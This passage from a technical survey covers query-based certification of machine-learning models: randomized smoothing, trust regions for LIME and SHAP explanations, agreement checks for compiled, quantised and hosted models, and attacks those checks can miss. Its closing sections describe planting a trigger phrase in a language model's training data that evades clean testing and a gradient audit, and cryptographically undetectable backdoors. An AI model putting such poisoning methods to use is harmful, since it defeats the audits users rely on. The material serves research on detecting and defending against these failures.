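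radius = σ (Φ⁻¹(f̄(x0)) − Φ⁻¹(θ)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.097.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves the property behind this formula for any function with values between 0 and 1. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) looks for a radius within which a classifier's average confidence stays above a threshold. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the property to a score for a network's internal representations.

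The number of features does not appear in the formula, so the analyst does not have to cover the region with queries. However, the radius describes a ball, and the largest cube inside it has a smaller half-width, about 0.020 with 23 features.

The certificate applies to the averaged score f̄, not to the fidelity of individual inputs. The average can be high even if some inputs, possibly including x0 itself, are violations. In the running example with 100 features and σ = 0.1, the average fidelity at the origin is 0.80, which is above θ = 0.75, but about 32% of the noisy inputs are violations because their features sum to more than 1 or less than −1.

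Smoothing a yes/no score gives a result that is easier to use. If the score is 1 for an input that meets the threshold and 0 for a violation, then 1 − f̄ is the fraction of noisy inputs that violate the threshold. When this fraction is 1% around x0 and σ = 0.1, the formula bounds it at 5% around every centre within 0.068 of x0. A volume certificate at one centre therefore gives weaker ones at all nearby centres. This also works for label agreement, which has no Lipschitz constant.

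In robustness testing, a developer can deploy the smoothed classifier, so the certificate applies to the model that users receive. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that these methods do not certify the original model. A lender that scores applicants with the original model needs reasons for those scores, but a certificate for an average over altered applicants does not show that the reasons are right for any one of them.

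The analyst also has to estimate f̄(x0) from random queries and use a lower confidence bound. If 10,000 queries give an average of 0.95, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a lower bound of about 0.935 at δ = 1%. The radius then falls from 0.097 to 0.084.

### Making smoothing cheaper

Robustness certificates can require even more sampling. The original method used up to 100,000 samples and took about 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026). RRISE replaces this sampling with a single run of a second network, trained to predict the smoothed class probabilities from the unaltered image.

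These predictions can be too high, so Park and colleagues correct them with held-out images. For each image, they compare the predicted probability of the top class with a lower bound from sampling. They then choose an offset large enough to cover most of the overestimates and subtract it from every later prediction. They compute the certified radius from the corrected probability.

On four image datasets, RRISE certified nearly as many correctly classified images as sampling with 10,000 runs per image. The largest difference was 0.84 percentage points. Because preparing the training data took so much computation, RRISE used less total computation than this sampling only after 50,000 to 100,000 images. The second network started from the original classifier's weights in these experiments, so an analyst with only black-box access could not train that version.

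The main comparison allowed a total failure probability of 25% for both methods, but that probability means something different for each. With sampling, it is the chance that random noise makes the test give a wrong result for a given image, and new samples could correct the error. With RRISE, it is mainly the share of future images for which the corrected prediction may still be too high, and running the network again on one of those images would give the same error.

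ProxC, by Zargarbashi and colleagues, instead fixes the radius in advance and decides only whether to approve an input. It adds noise to the input once, runs the classifier, and approves the input if the classifier's confidence exceeds a cutoff. Held-out inputs determine the cutoff, so that on average at most a chosen share of future inputs are approved even though a perturbation has changed their label.

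On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ProxC approved 56% of images and sampling certified 70%. ProxC used 51 runs of the classifier, 50 to choose the label and one for certification. Sampling used 2,000 runs, 1,950 of them for certification. Using sampling on the images that ProxC rejected raised the share approved to 72%, with an average of 829 runs.

| Method | Result | What the error probability covers |
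|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | a radius | sampling noise for each input |
| RRISE | a radius | mainly the share of inputs with an overestimated probability |
| ProxC | approval at a fixed radius | the share of all inputs approved in error |

ProxC's error limit was 5% of all images, including those it rejected. Since it approved 56% of the images, the guarantee allows up to about 9% of its approvals to be wrong. The measured error was 2.3% of all images, or about 4% of approvals.

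Both methods need calibration inputs that resemble the inputs they will later certify. A lender could in principle adapt the methods to certify an averaged fidelity score for thousands of applicants, but a guarantee that holds on average could hide frequent errors in a small group. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that ProxC's error rate can exceed its limit in rare classes.

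## Measurements on explanations and on compiled models

On real data, nobody knows the true size of a trust region, so experimenters have to judge the methods indirectly. They can check whether different searches end at similar sizes, whether an approximation holds for other inputs in the region, or whether a test detects a fault they planted.

### Ecertify on images and tables

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested Ecertify in 2024 on the FICO credit data (HELOC), the Arrhythmia table of heart-rhythm records, and two photo datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They picked five typical inputs from each dataset, explained each one with LIME and SHAP, and searched for the largest cube at θ = 0.75. Each search tested up to ten cubes, with a budget of 10 to 10,000 queries per cube. They averaged the results over ten runs.

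| Dataset | Features | Reference model | Preferred strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | boosted trees | unif |
| Arrhythmia | 195 | boosted trees | unif |
| CIFAR-10 | about 1,000 | VGG11 network | unifI |
| ImageNet | over 40,000 | ResNet50 network | adaptI |

They chose the strategy by weighing running time against how quickly the half-width stabilized as the budget grew. The pattern matches their synthetic results.

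All three strategies were much faster than the zeroth-order search, which sometimes stopped without returning a width. adaptI was usually the fastest, although uniform sampling had often been faster on the synthetic example. Queries to a real network take longer, so it helps more that adaptI checks for a violation after each stage and can reject a cube early, whereas uniform sampling makes all its queries before checking. LIME on images took longest because the software had to build a new mask for every image it sampled.

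In most cases the strategies and the zeroth-order search produced roughly the same half-widths. This agreement is weaker evidence that the half-widths are correct because all four methods run inside the same outer search. The cap it sets after a failure depends heavily on the number of features, so the methods could agree and still be wrong.

To save time, Dhurandhar and colleagues fitted LIME with 100 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and only ten on ImageNet, while LIME's default is 5,000. The ImageNet half-widths are therefore a poor guide to LIME as people normally use it.

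Ecertify can also test explanations that are not formulas. RISE, an explanation method for images, gives each pixel an importance weight. To apply one image's explanation to another image, Dhurandhar and colleagues multiplied the second image by the weights. Fidelity was 1 minus the resulting change in the model's score, so each fidelity value now required running the model on both the original image and the weighted one. On two CIFAR-10 images, the three strategies again reached similar half-widths.

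### Why LIME's regions were wider

LIME's regions were typically much wider than SHAP's. SHAP has to match the model exactly at the input it explains, while LIME fits a weighted average over the neighbourhood, so it can be less accurate at that input if this reduces errors elsewhere.

For example, suppose a model with one feature gives a score of 0.80 to anyone within 0.1 of the applicant and 0.50 to everyone else. One explanation predicts 0.80 everywhere, which exactly matches the model's score for the applicant. Another predicts 0.67 everywhere, a compromise between the model's two scores.

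| Explanation | Fidelity at the applicant | Fidelity further away | Half-width at θ = 0.75 | Half-width at θ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (0.80) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Compromise (0.67) | 0.87 | 0.83 | no limit | none |

The compromise does much better at θ = 0.75, but at θ = 0.90 it does not meet the threshold even at the applicant. Something similar happened with one of the FICO applicants, for whom LIME's fidelity was 0.87. LIME's explanation relied on the average age of the applicant's accounts and the number of satisfactory ones, while SHAP's relied mainly on the external risk estimate. Dhurandhar and colleagues consider SHAP's explanation more informative for this applicant, although it holds over a smaller region.

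Converting SHAP's contributions into a formula may also have narrowed its regions. In a linear formula, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the distance between the applicant's value and the average, so recovering the weight requires dividing the contribution by that distance. If a feature contributes 0.05 and the applicant is 0.01 from the average, the weight is 5, and a change of 0.05 in that feature alone moves the formula's output by 0.25.

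A fair comparison of two explanation methods therefore needs their fidelity at the centre and their half-widths at several thresholds. It should also include a constant explanation as a baseline.

### Reusing one explanation for many applicants

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested how many queries a lender could avoid by reusing explanations. They picked a random applicant from the FICO training data, computed a LIME explanation, and used adaptI to find its trust region, with 1,000 queries per cube. They then removed every applicant in that region and repeated the process until none were left. About a tenth as many explanations covered the whole dataset, and total queries fell by about 80%.

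However, they counted an applicant as covered as long as the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest, about 14 of the 23, fell inside the region. A covered applicant could therefore be outside the region on the other nine features, in which case the certificate does not apply. When they raised the requirement to 80%, the regions covered almost nobody except the applicants they were built for. The dataset has fewer than 7,000 training examples, spread very thinly over 23 dimensions.

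Dhurandhar and colleagues showed that reuse worked by measuring fidelity directly for the covered applicants. Average fidelity was above 0.75, and on the full dataset most of these applicants individually met the threshold. The measurements left out the few applicants for whom LIME's own explanation fell below the threshold. The result supports reusing explanations on this dataset, but a lender would have to check this empirical shortcut on its own data. Reusing explanations only where the certificate applied would save the lender almost no work, and the lender would also have to run the certification.

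The saving also depends on how many queries an explanation takes. Certifying one explanation can use up to 10,000 queries, while LIME uses 5,000 by default to compute one. If one applicant in ten needs an explanation, an 80% saving implies about 5,000 certification queries per explanation. If LIME used only 1,000 queries per explanation, as it did in the paper's other tests on this dataset, the saving would be about 40% with the same number of certification queries.

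Another experiment tested whether applicants in the same region have similar explanations. For 22 applicants with regions that did not overlap, Dhurandhar and colleagues computed new LIME explanations for people inside each region and for 100 random people outside it. They then compared these with the certified explanation:

| Average similarity to the certified explanation | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
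| Share of the top five features in common | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Rank correlation of the features | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The difference in the top five is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.4 of a feature. People inside a region are also closer to the explained applicant, and nearby applicants probably have more similar explanations with or without a certified region. Comparing them with people just outside the boundary would better test whether the boundary matters.

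### Adding features to an explanation

Later work changes which features the model can see instead of changing their values. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) treat an explanation as a set of features that is supposed to be enough for the model's prediction. They run the model with all other features hidden, then check whether the prediction stays the same when some of them are revealed. In one example, a vision model recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from the parts of a photo that LIME selected, but predicts a coral reef when three more patches are visible.

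An explanation is *hard stable* at radius r if adding any set of up to r hidden features leaves the prediction unchanged. *Soft stability* measures the stability rate τ, the probability that the prediction stays the same when the added set is drawn at random from all such sets. In the terms used for cubes, 1 − τ is the violating fraction, and the reference is a constant equal to the model's prediction from the explanation alone.

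Their Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) works like this:

1. Draw N random sets of up to r hidden features, each independently of the others.
2. Add each set to the explanation and run the model.
3. Report the share of runs in which the prediction did not change.

By Hoeffding's inequality, this share is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.1, as in the experiments, N is 150. If the observed rate is 95%, the true rate is then at least 85%, with 90% confidence. Lowering both ε and δ to 0.01 raises the required number of queries to about 26,500.

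SCA also has a version for hard stability, which certifies an explanation if the prediction stays the same in every sample. This is the zero-failure rule, and it needs only 22 queries at ε = δ = 0.1. It shows only that at most a fraction ε of the possible additions change the prediction, so despite its name it is a volume certificate and does not prove hard stability.

How SCA draws its samples also affects what the rate means. In the image experiments, a photo had 196 patches and the explanation kept a quarter of them, leaving 147 hidden. There are about 10^15 ways to add up to ten of these, and 93% of them add exactly ten. The rate at radius 10 therefore gives almost no information about adding one or two patches, just as uniform queries in a large cube almost never test inputs near its centre. Jin and colleagues mention that one could avoid this problem by measuring the rate separately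 for each number of added features and reporting the lowest.

Most of the possible sets contain about half of the hidden patches, so increasing the radius beyond about 90 barely changes what SCA samples.

Jin and colleagues tested SCA on three vision models with 2,000 ImageNet photos and on the language model RoBERTa with 10,653 tweets. On the photos, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from two gradient-based methods, and all four were more stable than random sets of patches. The differences were less clear on the tweets.

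They compared SCA with MuS, an earlier method that averages a model's predictions over copies of the input with features randomly removed. If each feature stays with probability λ, MuS certifies hard stability up to a radius of

(p1 − p2) / (2λ),

where p1 and p2 are the averaged probabilities of the two most likely classes. With λ = 0.25, the radius can never exceed 2, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 1.6, which means one added feature. SCA gave useful guarantees at much larger radii. But the two guarantees differ in kind, because MuS rules out every violation for the averaged model, while SCA limits how common violations are in the original one.

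Milder averaging, which kept each feature at least half the time, generally made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy. Only someone who can deploy the averaged model can use this option.

A stable explanation can still be a bad one, because soft stability compares each prediction with the prediction from the explanation alone, which may differ from the prediction for the whole photo. If the model predicts "dog" from the selected patches and "cat" from the full image, the explanation could be perfectly stable at "dog". One more query, on the full image, would reveal the mismatch. Jin and colleagues also note that the results depend on how many features the explanation keeps and how the hidden ones are masked.

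### Agreement between compiled models and their originals

A compiled model is supposed to match the original everywhere, so violations should be rare. Li and colleagues checked this for 21 combinations of an image classifier and a dataset. They compiled each classifier with TensorRT and with TorchInductor, the compiler built into PyTorch, and chose 20 inputs per combination for each compiler, for a total of 840 checks. Each check drew random images from a ball around the input and tested whether the original and compiled classifiers gave different labels on at most 0.1% of them.

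The checks produced 817 acceptances, 19 inconclusive results and 4 rejections. A typical check took about 13,300 samples, each run through both models. The rejections and inconclusive results came mostly from a few combinations, such as MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 under TensorRT, where the true rate was probably close to the limit.

The compiler mattered more than the type of network. TorchInductor's copies disagreed with the originals more often than TensorRT's on 19 of the 21 combinations. The median disagreement rate was 0.041% for TorchInductor and 0.0066% for TensorRT. In about half of the disagreements, the original model labeled the perturbed image differently from the unperturbed image.

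Each check has an error probability of up to 1%, so as many as eight of the 840 could be false acceptances even if the method works as intended. The acceptances also apply only to the balls that Li and colleagues sampled. None of the 21 combinations included ImageNet, so the images were small.

### Tightening the tolerance

A limit of 0.1% would still allow 1,000 changed labels per million inputs. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test at 0.01% on four combinations, with about 50 inputs each:

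| Model and dataset | Accepted at 0.1% | Samples per input | Accepted at 0.01% | Samples per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 49 of 49 | 15,000 | 34 of 49 | 1.09 million |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48 of 50 | 38,000 | 1 of 50 | 2.01 million |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 50 of 50 | 18,000 | 30 of 50 | 1.58 million |
| ResNet-34, SVHN | 50 of 50 | 13,000 | 48 of 50 | 405,000 |

Under the zero-failure rule, a limit ten times tighter needs about ten times as many samples. Here the tighter limit needed 30 to 87 times as many, because many inputs had a true disagreement rate close to it, and more samples were needed to determine whether the rate was above or below the limit. When Li and colleagues halved the radius, disagreements became rarer, every input passed at 0.01%, and the number of samples rose only about tenfold, to roughly 130,000.

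Each sample requires running both models, so a ResNet-18 check at 0.01% took about four million runs for a single input. A developer could run this check on a few critical inputs but hardly on a whole test set. Li and colleagues suggest rare-event methods such as multilevel splitting as future work.

### Planted faults

Li and colleagues checked whether the test detects compiler errors by changing the weights of one layer of ResNet-18 by a set percentage before compiling it. This imitates a compiler that calculates a constant slightly wrong. They compared the faulty copy with the original on 1,000 ordinary test images and in the neighbourhoods of 30 inputs. The neighbourhood test used the reference-stable definition, which counts only samples where the original keeps its label and the copy does not, with a limit of 0.1%.

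| Size of fault | Test labels changed | Violation rate near the inputs | Accepted | Inconclusive | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 of 1,000 | 0.025% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 of 1,000 | 0.038% | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 of 1,000 | 0.10% | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| 20% | 1 of 1,000 | 0.21% | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| 50% | 3 of 1,000 | 0.72% | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| 120% | 18 of 1,000 | 3.8% | 7 | 0 | 23 |

The smaller faults had little effect on the labels of the ordinary test images. A fault of 20% changed only one label, which a developer could easily attribute to rounding, since even a correctly compiled model sometimes changes a label. In the neighbourhoods, the same fault raised the violation rate about eightfold, and the test rejected more than half of the inputs.

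The limit has to be close to the rate the developer wants to detect. The 2% fault raised the violation rate by half but left it well below 0.1%, so no input was rejected. Li and colleagues estimate that detecting this fault would take a limit of about 0.03%. They measured the rates in the table with four million samples per fault, far more than a routine check would use.

The choice of inputs matters too. Even with the largest fault, the copy was accepted on seven of the 30 inputs, so a developer who checked only those seven would have approved a badly damaged copy.

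### Two real compiler faults

Li and colleagues also reproduced two documented faults in Torch-TensorRT, a tool that connects PyTorch to TensorRT. The first affects networks that rotate or stretch an image before classifying it. The original model blends neighbouring pixels, but the faulty converted model copies the nearest one. In the second, the converter miscompiles a layer in some vision transformers that process an image in windows. For each fault, they compared a faulty and a correct copy with the original near each of 30 inputs, again with a limit of 0.1%.

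| | Pixel-blending fault | Window fault |
|---|---|---|
| Test labels changed, correct copy | 0 of 10,000 | 3 of 10,000 |
| Test labels changed, faulty copy | 52 of 10,000 | 1,942 of 10,000 |
| Violation rate near the inputs, faulty copy | 6.5% | 17% |
| Lowest and highest rate for one input | 0.38% to 34% | 0 to 99% |
| Verdicts on the faulty copy | 30 rejected | 21 rejected, 6 inconclusive, 3 accepted |

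All 30 inputs passed with each correct copy. Rejecting the faulty copies took a median of about 1,000 samples for the first fault and 768 for the second, because a high violation rate can be detected with few samples.

Ordinary testing would have caught both faults. In a set of 1,000 test images, the pixel-blending fault would change at least one label about 99% of the time. The neighbourhood test also gives a verdict for each input, at a stated confidence. It showed that this fault changed labels more than ten times as often near the inputs as on the test images themselves. Two faults are too few to show which kind of testing finds more errors.

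The window fault shows how local these certificates are. The faulty copy changed almost a fifth of all test labels, yet three inputs correctly passed because the fault did not reach their neighbourhoods.

### Why a radius from one model reveals little about the compiler

Li and colleagues also searched for the largest radius at which a compiled model keeps the original label on at least 99% of samples. Because this search tests robustness, it also counts label changes that the original model would make.

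To find how many label changes the compiler caused, they ran both the original and the compiled model on the samples whose label changed at the certified radius. Between 95.1% and 99.8% of the changes also occurred in the original, so the compiler caused at most 4.9% of them. Since changes made up at most 1% of the samples, the compiler changed the label of at most about 0.05% of all samples. Nearly all of the tolerated changes come from the model's own sensitivity to noise, so only a large compiler fault would change the radius.

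The results on the planted faults confirm this. Across the range of fault sizes, the median radius fell only from 6.05 to 5.95, while the violation rate from the two-model test rose about 150-fold. Among the real faults, the pixel-blending fault reduced the radius by a median of 18%, but the window fault changed it by only 2%. The radius tracks how hard a model is to attack, but checking the compiler requires running both models.

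### The cost compared with PROVERO

Li and colleagues compared their test with PROVERO on these one-model radius searches because PROVERO was designed for them. On four combinations with 50 inputs each, their test averaged 83,000 to 130,000 samples per search, while PROVERO averaged 349,000 to 509,000. PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples, depending on how the new test calculates its bounds. The faster version of the new test took 0.3 to 6.5 seconds per search, and PROVERO took 0.8 to 25.9 seconds.

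When the violating fraction is between v0 and v0 + η, PROVERO may answer yes or no, while the new test should give no answer. Li and colleagues made the comparison fairer by forcing a version of their test to answer yes or no under PROVERO's rules, and PROVERO then used 2.3 to 2.4 times as many samples.

They also checked the error guarantee on simulated data, where they knew the true violation rate. In 10,000 runs with rates clearly above or below the limit, the test never gave a wrong answer. In 2,000 runs with rates between v0 and v0 + η, it gave one wrong answer. The test gave no answer in 88% to 100% of runs with rates near the limit, but it always accepted when the rate was at most half the limit.

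On ResNet-18, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% took 1.36 times as many samples, and halving η took 2.76 times as many. Neither change moved the median radius by more than one step of the search. The radius for a single input is less reliable than the median across inputs. When Li and colleagues repeated 20 searches with ten different random seeds, the median stayed between 6.28 and 6.65, but the radius for one input varied by as much as 1.40.

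### Quantised and hosted models

A similar question arises with the many companies that host language models whose weights are public. A customer cannot see whether a host has *quantised* the model (stored its numbers less precisely to save money) or replaced it with a cheaper one. Researchers have built several query-based checks, but those described here compare behaviour over a chosen set of prompts and do not certify a region around any one prompt.

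Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test whether answers from the hosted model and answers from the reference weights could come from the same distribution. Their preferred test compares the answers as strings of text and checks whether those from different sources are less alike than those from the same source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a range of alterations, including quantisation. They tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

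*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses even shorter answers. It repeatedly asks a model for, say, a random number between 1 and 100, and compares how often each answer appears. Models have characteristic answer frequencies, which can reveal a substitution.

In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measure the size of the difference. They sent 12 fixed prompts to hosted versions of a DeepSeek model, 50 times each, and compared the frequencies of the one-token answers with the probabilities from DeepSeek's own service. Their score is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. If the reference splits evenly between two answers and the hosted model returns them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. DeepSeek's own service scored about 0 when tested against itself, while six other hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and the test rejected all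 six. The rejections apply only to those 12 prompts in that period and do not show what caused the differences.

An average can hide occasional large deviations, so Wu and colleagues also had each host generate 20 long texts and measured how improbable each text was under the reference model. The two hosts with the most extreme deviations did not have the highest average scores on the 12 prompts. On one of them, the success rate on command-line tasks was 82.6% for the quarter of tasks that used the model least and 13.6% for the quarter that used it most. Tasks that need more output are probably harder anyway, so this is only weak evidence that the deviations caused the failures.

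An equality test starts from the assumption that the models are the same and rejects it only on evidence of a difference. A host can therefore pass because the models match or because the test used too few queries, and with enough queries even a harmless difference leads to a rejection. A volume certificate requires evidence of agreement before it accepts, and it tolerates differences up to a stated limit.

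Customers also need something to compare against. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, includes only one check of the served model that a customer can run alone, the test by Gao and colleagues. That test needs the reference weights to confirm a model's identity. If the weights are secret, a customer can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software-based method works reliably against a host determined to cheat, and favours secure hardware that can prove which code and weights it is running.

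In their 8-bit experiments, Li and colleagues searched around individual inputs for the radius at which a quantised image classifier keeps the original label, and 397 of 400 searches gave a usable result. These experiments don't measure agreement either. As with compiled models, the radius mostly reflects the sensitivity of the original network.

A local check of a quantised classifier would only need a different target, with both versions run on each sample and their labels compared. Checking a hosted language model is harder. Two identical models often give different answers to the same prompt because they sample words at random, so comparing single answers would count many harmless differences as violations. The host may also switch between versions during the test, which breaks the assumption that both models stay fixed.

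## Failures that a query-based certificate can miss

A volume certificate permits some violations, and an attacker might search for one, such as an image that a compiled copy labels differently from the original. As in the 100-feature cube, a directed search can find violations that random queries almost never find.

### Certified radii and attacks

Sampling may still show which inputs are easy to attack. Baluta and colleagues used PROVERO to find the largest radius around each image at which label changes stayed below 0.1%. They then ran the PGD and C&W attacks, which use a network's gradients to look for the smallest change to an image that alters the label the network gives it. Images with a larger certified radius generally took a larger change to attack.

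Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on 24 combinations of an image classifier and a dataset, and found a weaker relationship. In this table, the two correlations from Baluta and colleagues are for PGD and C&W, and the two from Li and colleagues are for TorchInductor and TensorRT:

| Networks | Study | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 38 networks | Baluta and colleagues | 0.86, 0.84 |
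| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Baluta and colleagues | 0.79, 0.69 |
| Average of 24 combinations | Li and colleagues | 0.55, 0.56 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Li and colleagues | 0.85, 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Li and colleagues | −0.01, 0.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Li and colleagues | −0.07, 0.20 |
| DeiT-Small, ImageNet | Li and colleagues | 0.77, 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.86 means the radius accounts for about 74% of the variation in attack difficulty, while 0.55 means about 30%. The two ResNet-50 results are hard to reconcile. The studies used different attacks, limits and images, and neither isolates the cause. The size of ImageNet's images cannot be the whole explanation, because DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, did well on them.

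A weak attack could be part of the reason. On vision transformers, Li and colleagues' first attack needed nearly the same size of change for every image, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. A better attack raised the rank correlation by 0.27 on average. Both studies also left out images on which the attack failed, which are probably among the hardest to attack.

Even a perfect correlation would show only that the radius puts inputs in the right order. It would not show how far away the nearest violation is. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at distance r from an image with 3,072 numbers. A random point in a ball of radius R moves towards the boundary by an amount with a standard deviation of about R/√3072. Label changes reach 1% of the ball when

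R ≈ r√3072 / 2.33 ≈ 24r.

The certified radius would be 24 times the distance an attacker needs. It would also correlate perfectly with that distance, because the same factor applies to every image. In experiments on quantised networks, Li and colleagues found that the radius grew 3.8 to 6.5 times as fast as the size of the attack. Real boundaries are not flat, and attacks do not always find the shortest route.

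The gap disappeared when only nine pixels could change. The median certified radius was then about 0.9 times the size of the attack. On more than half of the images, the certified radius was smaller than the attack, and random sampling had found label changes closer to the image than the attack had.

A certificate can also miss differences that matter to an attacker. In one setting, the attack succeeded on 71% of inputs with TorchInductor's default routines but on only 31% with automatically tuned ones. In another, the rates were 84% and 21%. Yet the certified radii were practically the same under both configurations on all 20 inputs that Li and colleagues checked.

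These experiments support using certified radii to compare the robustness of inputs or networks, at least where someone has checked the correlation. They do not show that a region is safe from attack, and they measure one model's robustness, not its agreement with another model. A user who expects attackers should also search the certified region for inputs where the models disagree, or try to prove agreement if the weights are available.

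### Samples that do not resemble real inputs

Many inputs in a cube could never occur. The FICO data include the average age of an applicant's accounts and the age of the oldest one, and the average cannot exceed the oldest. Uniform sampling ignores this rule because it changes each feature independently. Suppose an applicant's oldest account is 10 months older than the average, and each age can change by up to 20 months in either direction within the cube. About 28% of the samples will then have an average age above the age of the oldest account.

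If all the violations are among impossible applicants, the search makes the cube smaller than it needs to be. It is more dangerous if they are all among realistic applicants. If realistic applicants fill only 0.5% of the cube, the formula could be wrong for every one of them and a certificate with v0 = 1% would still be true.

A volume certificate carries over to real inputs if they are spread out enough. If no part of the cube is more than c times as likely under the real distribution as under the uniform one, the probability of a violation among real inputs is at most c × v0. With c = 10 and v0 = 1%, that is 10%. But if real applicants were spread evenly over half the range of each of the 23 features, c would be 2^23, or about 8.4 million, and the bound would be useless.

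Uniform samples also lie mostly near the surface of the region. With 23 features, 91% of a cube's volume is where at least one feature is more than 0.9w from the centre. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, practically every sample is more than 99% of the radius from the centre. The certificates of Li and colleagues therefore describe random changes of almost exactly the stated size. An analyst who cares about smaller changes can draw a distance uniformly between zero and the radius, then draw a random input at that distance.

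Some of the samples were also impossible images. In the nine-pixel experiment, valid pixel values covered a range of 3.25 units, but the median certified radius was 14.3 with one compiler and 16.8 with the other. In a separate check, restricting the samples around each handwritten digit to the range of values in the original image made the certified radii 1.55 times as large, because it removed half of the noise from the black background. The same network can therefore have quite different certified radii depending on which images count as possible.

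The remedy is to sample from a different distribution. The zero-failure rule works for any distribution from which the analyst can draw independent inputs, so a lender could use past applicants who fall inside the region. For v0 = 1% and δ = 1%, the lender would need 459 applicants who are representative of future ones. Few regions in the FICO data are likely to contain that many.

Another option is the autoencoder search that Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest. A lender could train an autoencoder to reduce each applicant's 23 numbers to, say, four. The search would sample a cube around the applicant's four numbers, turn each sample back into a full record and query both models on it. A well-trained autoencoder would rarely produce a record whose average age is above its oldest age. The gap between volume and worst-case certificates is also usually smaller in four dimensions than in 23.

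Dhurandhar and colleagues leave this for future work, and it has drawbacks. The autoencoder may not reproduce the original applicant exactly, so the analyst should still query the real record. The certificate would also cover only records that the autoencoder can produce, and the autoencoder would probably never vary a feature that never varied in the training data.

### A feature that is dormant in the data

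Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, show how much damage such a feature can do. Their *separation theorem* compares two models, f and f′, on data in which a feature v is always 0. Model f ignores v, while f′ adds v times a large weight W to its score:

f′(x) = f(x) + Wv.

The two models give identical outputs on all of this data, so they have the same accuracy, the same calibration and the same value for anything else computed from the inputs, correct labels and outputs. If v becomes 1 for some inputs after deployment, the scores for those inputs shift by W and f′ can start making mistakes. In a synthetic example with W = 8, accuracy after deployment was 0.41 for f′ and 0.82 for f.

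The dormant feature could be a planted trigger, or a sensor that is silent in normal conditions. Shakhovska and colleagues also prove that if this feature varies slightly in the data, the two models differ slightly in tests but can still diverge widely later.

They conclude that, under the theorem's conditions, an analyst who cannot see a model's weights, gradients or activations cannot certify it against such failures before deployment. They recommend auditing the model at the vendor, placing its weights in escrow, or running it on secure hardware.

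But the proof gives the certifier less than black-box access, allowing only samples from one distribution in which v is always 0. An analyst who can choose the inputs can tell f and f′ apart with one query where v = 1. The theorem distinguishes them by how sensitive the score is to each feature, which the analyst can also estimate by changing one feature at a time.

Ecertify would probably find the dormant feature, because its queries vary every feature in the cube. Suppose v runs from −0.5 to 0.5, W is 8, and f gives an applicant a probability of 0.5. Wv is added to the log-odds, so the two models' probabilities differ by more than 0.25 whenever v is more than 0.137 from 0, which is 73% of its range. Anchor boxes would miss the feature, because Havasi and colleagues limit each interval to the range found in the data, which here is a single point. An analyst can avoid this by also testing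 constant features at values outside the data.

A trigger that combines several features is much harder to find. If ten features must each fall within a particular hundredth of their range, a random query activates the trigger with probability 10^−20, and changing one feature at a time never activates it. The advice to seek internal access is sensible in such cases, although the theorem does not prove that access is necessary.

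Access to a model's internals may not be enough to find such failures either. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a language model to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most, and planted a trigger phrase in 20% of the training messages from one class. When they added the phrase to messages from the other class, the model misclassified 99% of them, compared with 39% for a model trained without the phrase. Testing the predictions on clean messages did not reveal the trigger. An audit that used the model's gradients also missed it, because the clean messages never activated it. The audit worked better on a linear model, whose weight for a planted cue is visible even when the messages don't contain the cue.

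### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious developer can give any classifier a *backdoor*, a hidden way to control its output. Anyone with the secret key can then get the output they want by slightly changing any input. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm that queries both the original and the backdoored classifier can find even one input on which they differ. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

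"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company could secretly sell applicants a service that tells them how to adjust the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves them.

If the clean model is the reference and the backdoored one is the copy, every efficient query-based search will find no disagreement between them. A volume certificate can still be true, because inputs that activate the backdoor are extremely rare. But every input is close to one where the models disagree, so a worst-case certificate would be false for all but very small regions.

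For some simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that someone with the weights and training data cannot detect, so even an audit with internal access can miss them. A valid proof of robustness would still rule out a backdoor, but no efficient verifier could reliably produce such proofs for clean models, because one that did could tell clean models from backdoored ones.

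They discuss several defences:

- The developer could prove that the training followed an agreed procedure, including its random choices. This takes much more computation than the training itself, and works best when the developer supplies only computing power and not expertise.
- The user could train the model a little further, but some backdoors survive this.
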